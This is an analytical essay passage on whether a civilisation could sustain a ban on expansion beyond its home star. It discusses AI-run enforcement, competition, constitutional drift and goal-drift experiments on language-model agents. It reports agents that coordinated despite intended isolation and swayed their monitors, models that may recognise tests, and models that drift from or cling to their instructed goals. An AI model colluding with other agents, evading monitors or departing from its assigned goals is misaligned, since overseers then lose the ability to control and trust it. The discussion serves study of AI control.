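Now suppose that one application in 100,000 exposes a flaw that all the copies share, perhaps because the ship carries a colony in a form that none of them recognises. The expected number of wrong rulings in a million years is then ten, more than 20,000 times as many as from independent errors alone. A panel of 21 judges would cut P, the chance of a wrong majority from independent errors, to about 3 in 100 million billion, but the expected number of wrong rulings would still be ten. If c is the chance of a shared error, the total risk is about c + P, and adding judges reduces only P.

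If each wrong ruling let out a ship that nobody could bring back, the shared flaw alone would create a 1 in 100,000 risk each year of ending the ban. At that rate, the ban would have only a 50% chance of lasting 69,000 years.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend using votes only to correct drift that is effectively random. They note that error correction assumes independent errors, which is reasonable for small hardware faults but not for a meteor that hits the whole computer. For flaws that all copies share, they rely on testing, varied briefings and inspection of the AIs' reasoning. But copies of one mind probably have the same blind spots, and resetting them restores the blind spots along with the goals. If smugglers found an argument that fooled one judge, it would probably fool the other ten, and next year's judges as well unless the institution had noticed and warned them.

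The theory of elections has the same weakness. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, a classic result in which majority voting combines the judgements of voters who are each more likely than not to be right. They point out that accuracy improves with the electorate's diversity as well as its size. Extra copies of one AI make the electorate larger but hardly more diverse. Goldstein and Salib also worry that if every AI had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could create the most voters and win. In a machine-run institution, whoever chose which copies sat on the panel would have similar power.

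AIs that are meant to be separate may also influence one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR and an outside researcher, found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated even though the company meant to keep them isolated from one another. The investigators used similar models to help analyse the incident. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that, according to METR's chief scientist, the agents' reasoning often swayed those models too. Supervision by less exposed copies is supposed to prevent this kind of influence. We can't tell from a single incident how often it would happen in an institution with better safeguards, but the incident does show that separate copies aren't automatically independent judges.

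A ban could make better use of several judges than most policies could. The institution might build three AIs on different principles and allow a launch only if all three agreed. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing a disguised colony ship, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it only once in a million billion cases. This rule would cause many more mistaken refusals, but a ban can tolerate them. However, the three designs would come from one civilisation, with the same science and perhaps the same teachers, so some of their errors would coincide. The institution would also have to make three kinds of AI loyal instead of one.

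### Making the machines loyal

The argument so far assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which is to build AGI with the goals they intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an AI aligned if it is good at pursuing its institution's goal and fails only by accident, never by trying to undermine the institution. AI staff therefore pose little threat to an institution that can survive accidents, as long as they stay aligned.

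Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of alignment. The AIs needn't be superhuman, and the institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid anyone else to run cheaper, less careful systems. The AIs' goals would only have to be close enough to what the founders wanted. The enforcers of a ban could disagree with the founders about whether some telescopes broke it, provided that they stopped every real colony ship. The three researchers think people could probably solve this version of alignment with enough time and investment. If AGI spreads before anyone has solved it, they expect misaligned AIs to end up in charge, and those AIs might well have goals that favor expansion.

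Developers can't yet show that their systems meet this standard. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic concluded in a report on its own models that the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave the same conclusion as their best guess, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

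The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report, so it is weak evidence about how well aligned the models are. The reviewers' reason for agreeing matters more here, because limited ability can't be what makes an institution's AIs safe if they have to be capable enough to run a civilisation. Testing is also a problem, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect their testers to avoid this because the testers would be at least as capable as the AIs they tested, and would notice anything that gave a test away.

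The problem may still be solvable. A dominant institution could spend centuries on it, whereas companies today are competing to release new models. But the case for a machine-run ban depends on a solution that nobody has found yet.

### Who would set it up

Even if the machines could be loyal, somebody would still have to give them uncontested power. In the book that Hanson reviewed, MacAskill argues that AGI could let a single group gain such power. The people who controlled AGI might become powerful enough to impose their values everywhere, leaving no rival values to displace them. AGI would also be potentially immortal, because software can outlast any computer that runs it.

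In Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that immortal machines would keep their values. He doubts that AGI would have a separate module that kept its values fixed, and points out that software rots even though it can last indefinitely. He also argues that immortality doesn't bring power. Until recently biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly and none has taken over the world. Hanson thinks only one scenario MacAskill offers could come close to producing a lasting takeover, and is sceptical of it. In that scenario, a single AI very quickly becomes more capable than everyone else combined.

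The point about values is less damaging to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman than to MacAskill, because they don't assume that values are in a separate module, and they expect resets and supervision to work even if some AIs drift. Software also rots largely because people keep altering it, which they would have less reason to do if technology had stopped changing. The doubt about a takeover is harder to answer, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly take the dominant institution as given. They do mention that most of the world's economic and military powers could peacefully agree to create one. Countries with different values could negotiate a compromise and build AIs to enforce it, so that none had to trust the others to keep their word.

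The founders wouldn't have to get everything right at once. They might begin with an institution expected to last a few decades, then use that time to make it last for centuries, and so on. Its hazard rate would fall as it aged. This helps with a weakness in Hanson's scenario, where society adapts to the government only after the government is old. The early danger would remain, since the institution would be least reliable at the start.

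Goldstein and Salib argue that writers on lock-in pay too little attention to how markets and democracies correct their course. They compare these writers to Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis, but didn't foresee the welfare state or the later rise in wages. No institution in history has been dominant in the sense the lock-in argument requires, and elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path from AGI to a dominant institution in a democracy. Democratic countries already have contracts, laws and treaties of various strengths, so they are unsure why anyone would want a bargain that nobody could ever undo.

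They also question whether machines would end rebellion. AIs with their own goals and little property might demand a share of the wealth, as poor citizens have, and their rulers would have to bargain with them. This objection applies only if alignment fails, because a fully aligned AI would make no such demands.

Even if Goldstein and Salib are right about democracies, their argument doesn't make a ban more secure. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman want to correct errors by returning to the original goal, whereas democracies correct them by dropping policies that voters have come to regret. Voters only have to know that things are going badly, not what would work better. Suppose a democracy holds an election every five years, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading it to repeal the ban. The ban would then have only an even chance of lasting about 3,500 years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman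 allow for institutions that are stable except that people can change them by voting, but a ban in such an institution would last only as long as voters wanted it.

The historical evidence against dominant institutions is also weaker than it seems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that a world government hasn't been technologically feasible for long, so we can infer little from its absence. If there is some fixed chance each year that a society enters a stable state, it will eventually enter one. Democracies would therefore have to keep preventing dominance for as long as civilisation lasted. To enforce a ban on expansion, though, a dominant institution must also arise before the first independent colony.

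Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, finds lock-in plausible but considers it one of the weaker parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He thinks advanced technology could remove many causes of social change, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited knowledge of what their people are doing. Military competition between societies is an exception, because a government with perfect control at home could still face an attack from outside. He is "far from confident" about his reasoning, and distinguishes three kinds of future, in which governments lock in whatever they choose, competition selects the most productive and aggressive, or events remain truly unpredictable.

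He gives three ways in which the competition might end. Whoever first built advanced AI might gain such a lead that power on Earth became concentrated in their hands. The major powers might divide the galaxy between them and agree never to invade one another's territory. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack. The second and third, as he describes them, involve settling other stars, which a ban forbids, so only the first would leave a ban in place.

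## The case that competition ends every ban

The case against lasting bans starts with many groups that decide for themselves, whereas Hanson's government and the machine-run institution both start with a single authority that nobody can challenge. If just one group expands, its descendants soon outnumber everyone who stayed at home, whatever the majority wanted, so a ban has to hold in every group at all times.

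### One exception is enough

Hart used this argument in 1975 against every explanation of the empty sky that depends on what aliens want or how they govern themselves. Such explanations include the ideas that most civilisations prefer contemplation, blow themselves up, or visit other planets without settling. Hart argued that a cause that works half the time, or even 90% of the time, isn't enough. If each of 100 civilisations independently has a 90% chance of staying at home for good, the chance that they all do is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. With 10,000 civilisations, even if each has a 99.9% chance of staying, the chance that they all do is about 1 in 22,000.

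The same calculation applies to independent groups within one civilisation, if they can afford to leave. Hart estimates that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about nine times its own weight in nuclear fuel to speed up and slow down again, which a rich minority might be able to afford.

In *The 'Great Silence'*, Brin (1983) reviews explanations of the missing aliens and assumes that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. A ban is such a mechanism, so this principle doesn't rule one out, but anyone who proposes a ban has to explain how it would be enforced.

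A simple model shows how much one exception matters. Suppose that 1,000 people escape from a home system whose population stays at 10 billion, and that their numbers double every thousand years. After t years their descendants number

N(t) = 1,000 × 2^(t/1,000)

| Years after the escape | Descendants of the escapees | Share of everyone who is still at home |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 million | 99.99% |
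| 20,000 | 1 billion | 91% |
| 30,000 | 1.1 trillion | 0.9% |
| 40,000 | 1,100 trillion | 0.0009% |

The two populations are equal after about 23,000 years. The starting numbers hardly matter. If only ten people escape, catching up takes 6,600 years longer, and if the home population is a thousand times larger, it takes 10,000 years longer. Even if the escapees' numbers double only once every 100,000 years, they catch up in 2.3 million years.

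Exponential growth can't continue forever, because settlers run out of room. Brin's review notes that the number of settled sites grows only with the cube of the radius the settlers have reached, and more slowly if the older settlements die out. Suppose the frontier moves at 1% of the speed of light, stars are as common as they are near the Sun, and each system can hold 10 billion people. After about 43,000 years, the settlers have filled all the space they can reach by then, about a million systems, and the people at home are roughly one in a million of the total. The people at home may still be keeping their ban, but it no longer determines what their civilisation does.

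### The race at the frontier

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out how settlers would behave after competing for many generations. In the model, ships called seeds land at "oases" such as stars, gather resources for a while and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so whoever arrives first keeps the system. The number of seeds that one oasis successfully delivers to the next generation is

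G = R/(C × A)

where R is the resources available for launching seeds, C is the cost of each seed, and A is the number that must set out for one to survive the journey.

If, on average, more than one of the seeds launched from a frontier oasis survives to settle another (G above one), some settlers can leave a little earlier or fly a little further and still maintain their numbers. Their descendants pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until G falls to one. The leading settlers then move at the highest average speed they can sustain, even if their ancestors had no interest in speed.

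Rules are hard to enforce in such a race. In a mailing-list post of March 1998, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch settlers who slip ahead of the frontier grow roughly exponentially with their lead. His correspondent, Wei Dai, accepted that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. A ban on expansion leaves no other colonists in the area, so any pursuit has to start from home.

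Settlers might not have to race in this way. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, so selection acts on them over many generations. If ships flew directly to distant targets, there would be few generations, and competition might change the settlers much less. Either way, the ban would have ended with the first settlement that nobody could bring back.

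### Competition from outside

Even a perfect ban covers only one civilisation, and others may expand. In a 2021 model by Hanson and colleagues, loud civilisations appear at random, spread at a constant speed and stop only when they meet one another. The researchers fitted the model to the number of difficult steps in the evolution of life on Earth, the date humans appeared, and the absence of visible alien territory. They estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

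That estimate assumes that both sides are expanding. If one stayed at home, the other would have to cover the whole distance, so the wait would be roughly twice as long. The neighbours' arrival would set an external deadline for the ban, because they would have taken all the surrounding space and might not leave the home system alone. This could threaten a ban that has to last a billion years, though not one that only has to last a million.

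The same model produced the limit mentioned earlier. We can expect our galaxy to have had another quiet civilisation at some point in its history only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations turn loud. Each loud civilisation eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so loud civilisations must start very far apart. If they develop from quiet ones, quiet ones can be common only if they very rarely turn loud. For us to expect another quiet civilisation in our galaxy now, the chance of turning loud must be below about 1 in 10 million, assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years on average. By contrast, the median answer in a Twitter poll by one of the researchers implied a 40% chance that humanity would turn loud.

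These figures don't measure how often bans fail. A civilisation can also stay quiet because it dies out or never learns to travel between stars. The model also assumes that loud civilisations exist, mainly because they would explain why humans appeared so early in the history of the universe.

### A future that nobody chose

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* applies the same reasoning to much more than space travel. It defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, most hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves.

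Modern countries seem freer to choose. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for instance, although Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. But this freedom may not last. Technology has recently changed too fast for selection to spread the institutions that work best at any one level of technology. If technology stopped changing, selection would have time to spread them. Hanson expects a world government to be more secure once technological progress ends, but if several powers were still competing then, the end of progress would make their competition more decisive.

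Assadi lists three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future:

- A world government bans practices that would give some groups a competitive advantage.
- Independent powers coordinate well enough to achieve the same result without a government.
- Defence is so much stronger than attack that each group can safely ignore its competitors.

Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, coordinated on a small scale without a government. They limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. A ban on expansion could work similarly if several powers watched one another's launches.

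Strong defence wouldn't preserve a ban. Assadi suggests that some hunter-gatherers, perhaps including those of the Andaman Islands, kept their way of life because farmers couldn't yet reach them by sea. Strong defence might similarly protect the home population from an expanding colony, but it would also protect the colony, so the home population could not force it to come back.

Assadi also shows how to use the conditions to calculate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future. If such a future is certain when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least the chance that there is no world government, times the chance that coordination then fails, times the chance that defence then fails to dominate. With illustrative values of 50%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 15%. Only a world government or coordination could sustain a ban, and the first two values give a 30% chance that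 neither will exist.

A world government makes it possible to choose the future but doesn't guarantee it. Assadi points out that if one ruled for a million years and then broke up into competing states, competition would resume after only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can still support life.

### Many groups under one government

Selection can only favour variants that survive long enough to reproduce. A faction that wants to leave but never manages to send a ship has no descendants at other stars, however well they would have done there. A government can stop such factions early, much as a body can destroy an abnormal cell before it becomes a tumour. Hart's multiplication then does not apply, because the groups are not independent.

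Suppose a civilisation contains 10,000 groups, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to leave in any century. If nobody stops them, the chance that they all stay for a century is about 1 in 22,000. If a government stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, the chance rises to 99%, but the ban still has only an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the government would have to stop all but about 7 in a million attempts. Relying on one government also creates a shared weakness, since if it collapses or its goals drift, all 10,000 groups could try to leave at once.

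Hanson's frontier work is compatible with this reply. His 1998 model assumes that settlers' values vary, that colonies are free to act on them and that nobody enforces property rights in empty systems. It describes what happens after settlers escape but doesn't show that they must. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. He can therefore consistently predict a ruthless race if settlers get away and a lasting ban if a government forms first.

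The one-exception argument is therefore much stronger against the claim that bans explain the silent galaxy than against any particular ban. Separate civilisations have no common government, so Hart's multiplication applies to them in full. Within a single civilisation, whether a ban lasts depends on how reliable the enforcer is.

### Restraint without a rule

An enforcer would have less to do if few people wanted to leave. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes in the 1998 paper, argued that aggressive civilisations don't survive long after inventing weapons that can destroy them, so those that last long enough to settle the galaxy are the least likely to want an empire. But this selection would only weed out violent civilisations, and a peaceful one might still want to expand. It would also weaken once there were colonies, because a war at one star could leave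 the others unharmed.

Haqq-Misra and Baum base their argument on resources rather than war. They observe that some human populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, haven't grown exponentially, and that world population growth is slowing. But they accept that a slow-growing civilisation could still colonise space. Slow growth would be enough to defeat a ban. A population growing at 0.001% a year takes 69,000 years to double, but 1,000 escapees growing at that rate would overtake a home population of 10 billion in about 1.6 million years. Settlers who exhausted their resources would die out, leaving the galaxy to those who grew as fast as they safely could.

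Ćirković makes the more ambitious argument that minds with no genes to pass on would lose all desire to grow. He adds that a civilisation becomes less efficient as it spreads out, since messages take longer to arrive, and that an empire's rulers could turn its forces against their own citizens.

However, selection can act on any variants that differ in how successfully they copy themselves, with or without genes, and software is very easy to copy. Assadi therefore expects digital minds to evolve quickly if nobody controls the competition between them. One of Ćirković's own examples is the society of computerised minds in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where sending copies of oneself across space takes few resources and the minds expand freely. If even one of them wanted as many copies of itself as possible, its descendants would soon dominate.

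Ćirković also argues that city-states have been far more common in history than empires, which number no more than two dozen, but concedes that this is the weakest part of the case. Selection depends on how much territory and how many people each type of state ends up with, and few city-states are still independent.

Voluntary restraint would therefore survive selection only if no expansionist variant ever arose, or if something stopped any that did. Restraint could still help a ban by reducing how often anyone tries to leave.

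### When leaving becomes cheap

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) argues that restraint becomes even less likely once machines can build, repair and extend industry in space with little help from living beings. A civilisation could then expand without sending settlers, using small robotic probes that carry scientific archives, genomes and the means to make more machines from local materials.

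Ivliev considers a 10 kg probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy would be about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, roughly the energy of the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could, in 10,000 years, send one to each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. If each successful probe produced two or three more, there could be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years.

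The energy figure does not include the energy needed to slow down at the destination, and nobody has built a 10 kg machine that could start an industry there. Ivliev guesses that humanity could reach the necessary level of automation in 50 to 200 years.

Ivliev expects at least some civilisations to send probes as backups. A civilisation has reason to do so if

pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years that a disaster at home would destroy a civilisation without backups, V is the value it places on its own survival and heritage, and c is the cost of the probes as a share of its energy budget. If c is tiny, almost any concern for survival is enough. Some civilisations might still refuse, perhaps because their AI advisers thought expansion wasteful, but Ivliev doubts that all of them would. Ivliev's preferred explanation for the silence is that no old civilisation within reach of us ever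 attained this level of automation.

A government that fears colonies might refuse to send probes even if they were free. If a backup has a chance r of becoming a rival that would do harm D, the condition becomes pV > c + rD, and cheaper probes reduce c but not rD. Ivliev would limit replication and let the launching civilisation shut down any of its probes. But if a million probes were ordered to shut down and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ignoring the order, about ten would carry on, and any that kept copying themselves could repeat the growth in the table.

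Cheap probes would threaten a ban most if private groups could launch them without the government's consent, because the enforcer would then have to stop far more launch attempts.

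## How goals drift, and how far drift can be slowed

An enforcer with all the ships and sensors it needs may still let a ban lapse because it no longer cares about the ban. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new facts or arguments among the things that change human goals, and they suspect that this flexibility helped our ancestors survive. Institutions made of people are exposed to all of these influences, and they also have to replace their members, whose successors may have different goals.

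### Succession

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks the main weakness of totalitarian governments is that their leaders die. In a summary of his argument on Econlib (2005), he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. The Soviet Communist Party still held power until 1991, and the Chinese party holds it today. Both parties stayed in power while dropping some of their founders' main goals, and a government could lose interest in a ban on expansion in the same way, without any revolt.

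Caplan argues that rulers who want successors like themselves face a dilemma. Shielding future leaders from foreign ideas makes the country fall dangerously behind its rivals, but leaders who see how people live elsewhere may lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind. Caplan therefore considers world government the main political danger, and anything that helps solve the succession problem the main technological one. A world government and a solution to the succession problem would also make a ban on expansion easier to keep.

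Two countries are a small sample, and both had economic problems that might have pushed any new leader towards reform. Longer lives might not slow drift much. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, presumably because most dictators lose power for other reasons before they die of old age.

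If a government changes leaders every 20 years, a ban has to survive 50,000 successions to last a million years. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting that long, each new leadership must have less than a 1.4 in 100,000 chance of lifting it. Careful selection of successors would help, but if each leader were still 0.1% less committed to the ban than the one before, commitment would halve in about 14,000 years.

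### Staff with their own ends

The leaders may stay loyal while the people who work for them do not. The Ottoman sultans created the Janissaries as an infantry corps of slaves, who could not marry or practise a trade and so had no interests outside the army. Over several centuries the soldiers won the right to marry, enrolled their sons and went into business. The corps kept its name and privileges, but it overthrew sultans who tried to reform the army, even though it was supposed to protect them. Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

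Self-interest would give the officers who enforce a ban on expansion more reason to keep the ban than to make it effective. Their jobs would depend on the ban, so they would probably oppose its repeal. But if nobody tried to leave for a thousand years, they would find it hard to justify their budget, so they might quietly tolerate a few smugglers. They could also make money by selling exemptions.

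Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think human institutions control poorly aligned staff surprisingly well, and expect AI staff who start out sharing the institution's goal to be easier to manage. They compare two ways to supervise AI staff. Every supervisor could learn the goal and judge other AIs by it, or a central interpreter could decide what the goal requires while supervisors only checked that everyone understood and followed its rulings. They favour the central interpreter for a complex goal because the institution could put a lot of effort into one good interpretation, staff would know where to take unfamiliar cases, and departments would be less likely to develop rival versions of the goal. The main drawback is that the interpreter's errors would spread throughout the institution, although several interpreters could share the job.

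A ban is simple enough to need less centralisation. Each patrol could hold its own copy of the rule and have the power to stop any ship that appeared to break it. If two patrols disagreed about a ship, the ship would stay at home. The central interpreter could still hear appeals, but it could not open the border by itself.

### New readings of an old text

Constitutions are among the most deliberate attempts to bind future governments. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 and found that half of them last no more than about 19 years. A ban would need a hazard rate about 50,000 times lower to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Individual rules probably last longer than constitutions do, because a new constitution often keeps much of the old one. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also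 found that constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend. This is of little help to the founders of a ban, because making it easier to amend could also make it easier to repeal.

The meaning of a rule can also change while its wording stays the same. Since 1787 the US Constitution has given Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States". In 1942 the Supreme Court decided that this power extended to wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals. By then the country had a national economy and a government that wanted to manage it, and the judges interpreted the clause broadly enough to allow that.

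If a charitable donor's purpose becomes impossible, English and American courts can openly redirect the money to a similar one, under a doctrine called cy-près. Francis Jackson, who died in Boston in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery and to help fugitive slaves. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, and in 1867 a Massachusetts court redirected the money to educating freed slaves and helping poor Black people in and around Boston. Jackson might well have approved. But a court that treated a ban on expansion this way could end it in good faith. Suppose the founders banned colonies for fear of war, and 50,000 years later everyone agreed that interstellar war was impossible. A judge faithful to the founders' purpose would then have a good argument for allowing colonies.

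The Ise shrine in Japan has kept a practice for much longer. Its priests have had the main buildings rebuilt on neighbouring plots roughly every 20 years since 690, except for a gap of more than a century during civil wars, and completed the 62nd rebuilding in 2013. People continued to rebuild it even though their reasons and the institutions in charge changed. The shrine once accepted offerings only from the emperor, but later drew millions of ordinary pilgrims. In the 1870s the government abolished its hereditary priesthoods and made it the head of a national system of shrines, and after 1945 it became a private religious body.

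The shrine is a better model for a ban than the trust, because a ban works as long as people in a million years still stay at home, even if their reasons are not the founders'. In this respect a ban is easier to keep than a goal such as human happiness, which a civilisation could ruin by keeping up outward forms and forgetting their purpose. But the shrine's practice is a poor guide to how long a ban might last. It is a famous survivor among many customs that died out, and few people have had much to gain by stopping it.

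Many people would gain from a narrower definition of "expansion". A mining company might argue that a base at another star is not self-sufficient if it imports one vital part from home every century. Astronomers might say that an observatory run by machines is not a settlement. Dissidents might claim that a comet a light year from the Sun still belongs to the home system. The enforcers might make the most persuasive request, for bases at nearby stars to catch anyone who slipped past them. Each exception would set a precedent for the next.

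The founders could make such arguments harder by replacing the word with a physical limit. They might, for example, ban any object heavier than one gram from travelling more than a tenth of a light year from the Sun. This would also rule out harmless telescopes, and a limit set too high could still permit colony ships. If the founders had allowed objects of up to 100 kg because they thought no colony ship could be so small, the 10 kg probes that Ivliev imagines would be legal.

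### Technology that rewards new values

Ivliev's probes would change what a ban achieves, but new technology can also change what people want. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of farming, which brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchical government, so people who had valued equality probably came to accept hierarchy. The printing press later helped Protestantism by changing which ideas could spread easily.

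Something similar could weaken a ban long before anyone built a starship. If people learned to live comfortably in small artificial habitats far from the Sun, those who enjoyed isolation would move there. They would raise children who had never seen a planet, and might come to resent orders from a central government. A journey to another star would then seem less strange to them than to us.

This source of drift should end once a civilisation has invented everything it can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it could stop mattering earlier, if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it. They also think global values might stabilise without much deliberate effort if technology had stopped advancing, people no longer died of old age, and AIs could serve any goal equally well.

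The period before that could be turbulent. Digital minds could think much faster than human brains, and wars and shifts of power might speed up with them. If events happened a thousand times as fast, a decade would bring as much history as 10,000 years do now. A government of unaided humans might not keep any policy through such a decade. Its yearly hazard rate would rise even if each event was no more dangerous than before.

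### Reflection and argument

People also change their minds when they hear a good argument. The case against a ban on expansion is easy to make, because colonies could give good lives to trillions of people and would protect civilisation against a disaster at home. Every generation of the ban's supporters would have to answer this argument, perhaps without having seen the dangers they feared, because the ban had worked.

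Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that any institution that thinks hard enough about ethics may eventually reach much the same conclusions, wherever it starts. This might happen if there are moral facts that careful thinkers can discover. It would be worse for a ban, because an institution could then keep an arbitrary goal only by refusing to ask certain questions. A civilisation would hardly need a ban if the shared conclusion favoured staying at home, and if it favoured expansion, the ban would survive only where people had stopped doing moral philosophy.

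Nobody knows whether moral views converge in this way. But refusing to ask dangerous questions is also difficult, because somebody has to recognise them. Censors may miss an argument in an unfamiliar form unless they understand it well, and understanding it may convince them.

### Cultural drift

Norms can also drift without any new technology or argument. In Hanson's account of cultural drift, thousands of small cultures once competed, and those with harmful norms tended to die out or copy more successful neighbours. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged many of them into a few very large cultures, and peace and wealth have made these less likely to collapse. Their norms still change, perhaps faster than ever, but competition no longer removes the harmful changes. Hanson's main example is the fall in birth rates to levels at which populations shrink.

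A ban only needs its supporting norms to stay the same, so it doesn't matter here that Hanson may be too quick to treat norms that help a culture grow as better norms. A civilisation under one government would be an extreme case of weak competition. Attitudes towards leaving might swing back and forth for thousands of years with no rival to punish a swing towards tolerance, and one long swing that way might be enough for somebody to leave.

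### Random and directional drift

Some of these changes have no preferred direction, while others push steadily one way. A simple calculation shows why the difference matters. Suppose that every 25 years a new generation of officials moves an institution's goals by one unit, with an equal chance of moving towards stricter or looser enforcement. These steps partly cancel out, so after n generations the goals are typically √n units from those of the founders. After a million years, or 40,000 generations, that distance is 200 units.

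If a slight bias also moves the goals 0.01 units towards looser enforcement each generation, perhaps because exemptions are profitable, those steps never cancel. They add up to 0.01n units after n generations, or 400 units in a million years. After 2,500 years, though, the bias has contributed only one unit, while the random part is typically 10. The bias takes 250,000 years to catch up. Historians with only a few thousand years of records could easily miss a bias that would eventually determine whether the ban survives.

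The table compares some remedies for drift. With averaging, 100 groups of officials drift independently and the institution follows their average view. With resetting, the officials return to the founders' standard every 2,500 years. In the last row, they return instead to the latest official reading of that standard, and each new reading is 0.1 units looser than the one before.

| Method | Typical random drift after a million years | Directional drift after a million years |
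|---|---|---|
| No correction | 200 units | 400 units |
| Average of 100 independent groups | 20 units | 400 units |
| Accurate reset every 2,500 years | at most 10 units | at most 1 unit |
| Reset to the latest reading, each slightly looser than the last | at most 10 units | about 41 units |

Averaging makes random drift much smaller but has no effect on a bias that all the groups share. Resets correct both if the original standard still exists and officials still obey it. Resetting to their predecessors' practice instead corrects nothing. A small misreading of the original does little harm, even if officials repeat it at every reset, but small errors build up if each reading starts from the last one.

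The machine-run institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose uses both methods, and digital storage should keep its original standard intact. It is uncertain whether AIs would continue to follow the standard when their recent experience suggested acting differently. Researchers have begun to test this on a very small scale.

### Drift in language-model agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated investment fund. They told each model either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. They then pressured the models with news of more successful competitors and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but never directly told them to change their goals. They measured how far the share of its budget that a model invested according to its goal fell below its share without the pressure.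 A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2, and the maximum score was 1.

Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the models were briefly told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they were briefly told to lower emissions. A more forceful instruction to pursue only the stated goal greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, the models first had to pursue the opposite goal as a step towards their real one, then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better and never made purchases that counted as drift in 240 runs, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 80 at 95% confidence.

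Models that failed to switch back often failed through inaction. They were more likely to keep old investments that no longer fitted their goal than to buy new ones that didn't fit. An AI guarding a ban might likewise never approve a forbidden launch but fail to shut down an outpost that was legal when founded.

Arike and colleagues also looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the earlier trading with a long stretch of meaningless text, most models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was probably not the cause. When they filled the record with examples of the model giving nonsensical replies, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that models tend to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

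Newer models resist direct pressure better but can pick up drift from other models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several models continued in its direction, even though the original instruction was still in place. These included Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown no drift when they started from scratch. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments.

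The standard survived, but some of the models didn't return to it, which is the risk shown in the random-walk table. To make resets reliable, an institution would therefore have to restore a judge's original state and also keep past cases from it. But a judge that didn't know the past cases might contradict them.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal itself halfway through some runs. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually carried on with the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. This kind of inertia could help protect a ban if somebody tampered with the instructions, but it could also obstruct the founders if they tried to correct a mistake.

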